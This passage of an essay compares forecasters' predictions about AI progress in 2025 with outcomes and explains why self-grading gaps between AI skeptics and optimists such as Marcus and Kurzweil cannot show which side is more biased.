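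| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about one benchmark, too pessimistic about two and close on the others. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and more public concern than there was.

Resolving fixed questions still took some judgment, but no participant could choose a favourable reading afterwards and have it count. The RE-Bench result came from a single model on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result after publishing its analysis. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI dropped one of the categories during the year, so nobody could resolve the question about it.

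Ajeya Cotra, who came third, described how tempting such a reading can be. She had forecast revenue of about $17 billion. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025 rather than December's revenue multiplied by 12. The total for the year was very close to $17 billion, so this explanation would have turned her worst miss into an excellent forecast. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the survey's annualized starting figure, and she still counted the forecast as a miss. She pointed out that the starting figure was probably too low, which would make her error smaller, and Epoch AI raised the same problem.

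Cotra was also quick to mark herself down. In *Hurtling through 2026*, she wrote that she at first thought her forecast about AI and top mathematics journals had "clearly fallen", and only later found the case ambiguous.

Epoch AI thought the survey's participants were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone else in the world, but the participants still underestimated revenue. The median participant also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Epoch AI noted that this fits a study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) drastically underestimated how much AI could help in this area.

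People with no reputation as skeptics to protect made the same kind of mistake as the skeptics, so Marcus making it is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. A pattern in how he grades his forecasts afterwards would be better evidence.

### Why these cases can't give a rate of bias

Large gaps between self-grades and outside grades are not limited to skeptics. Habryka's total for Marcus, a skeptic, was 54 percentage points below Marcus's own. Armstrong's two groups gave Kurzweil, perhaps the best-known optimist in the field, totals 44 and 56 points below his own, and Surge AI's total for Alexander was 40 points below Alexander's.

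The numbers can't show which side is worse at grading itself, partly because they measure different things. Habryka gave partial credit on seven items, while Armstrong's volunteers rated 172 statements and were told to resist charitable readings. Alexander's gap comes from two pictures.

Optimists and skeptics can also grade themselves generously in different ways. An optimist who predicts that a technology will arrive can call a miss "essentially correct" and wait, because a technology that arrives late usually stays. Waiting doesn't help a skeptic who predicts that it won't arrive by a certain date, so the skeptic has to argue that what arrived doesn't count, as Brooks did with Waymo. A skeptic who predicts a crash, however, can wait as an optimist does.

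The bigger problem is that people regrade a list when they suspect its author was too generous, and write about it when they find that he was. If 90 of 100 forecasters grade themselves fairly and the other ten inflate their scores by 50 points, the average inflation across all 100 is five points, but critics who examine only those ten will find an average of 50. Marcus attracts more critics than most forecasters, so a comparison based on published disputes could make skeptics look worse even if they were no more biased than anyone else.

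A fair comparison would include every skeptic and optimist who published a dated list of predictions in a particular January, chosen before anyone knew the results. The same graders would mark all the lists without seeing the forecasters' names or self-grades. If the gap between self-grades and outside grades typically varied by about 25 points from one person to the next, researchers would need roughly 100 people on each side to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between skeptics and optimists.
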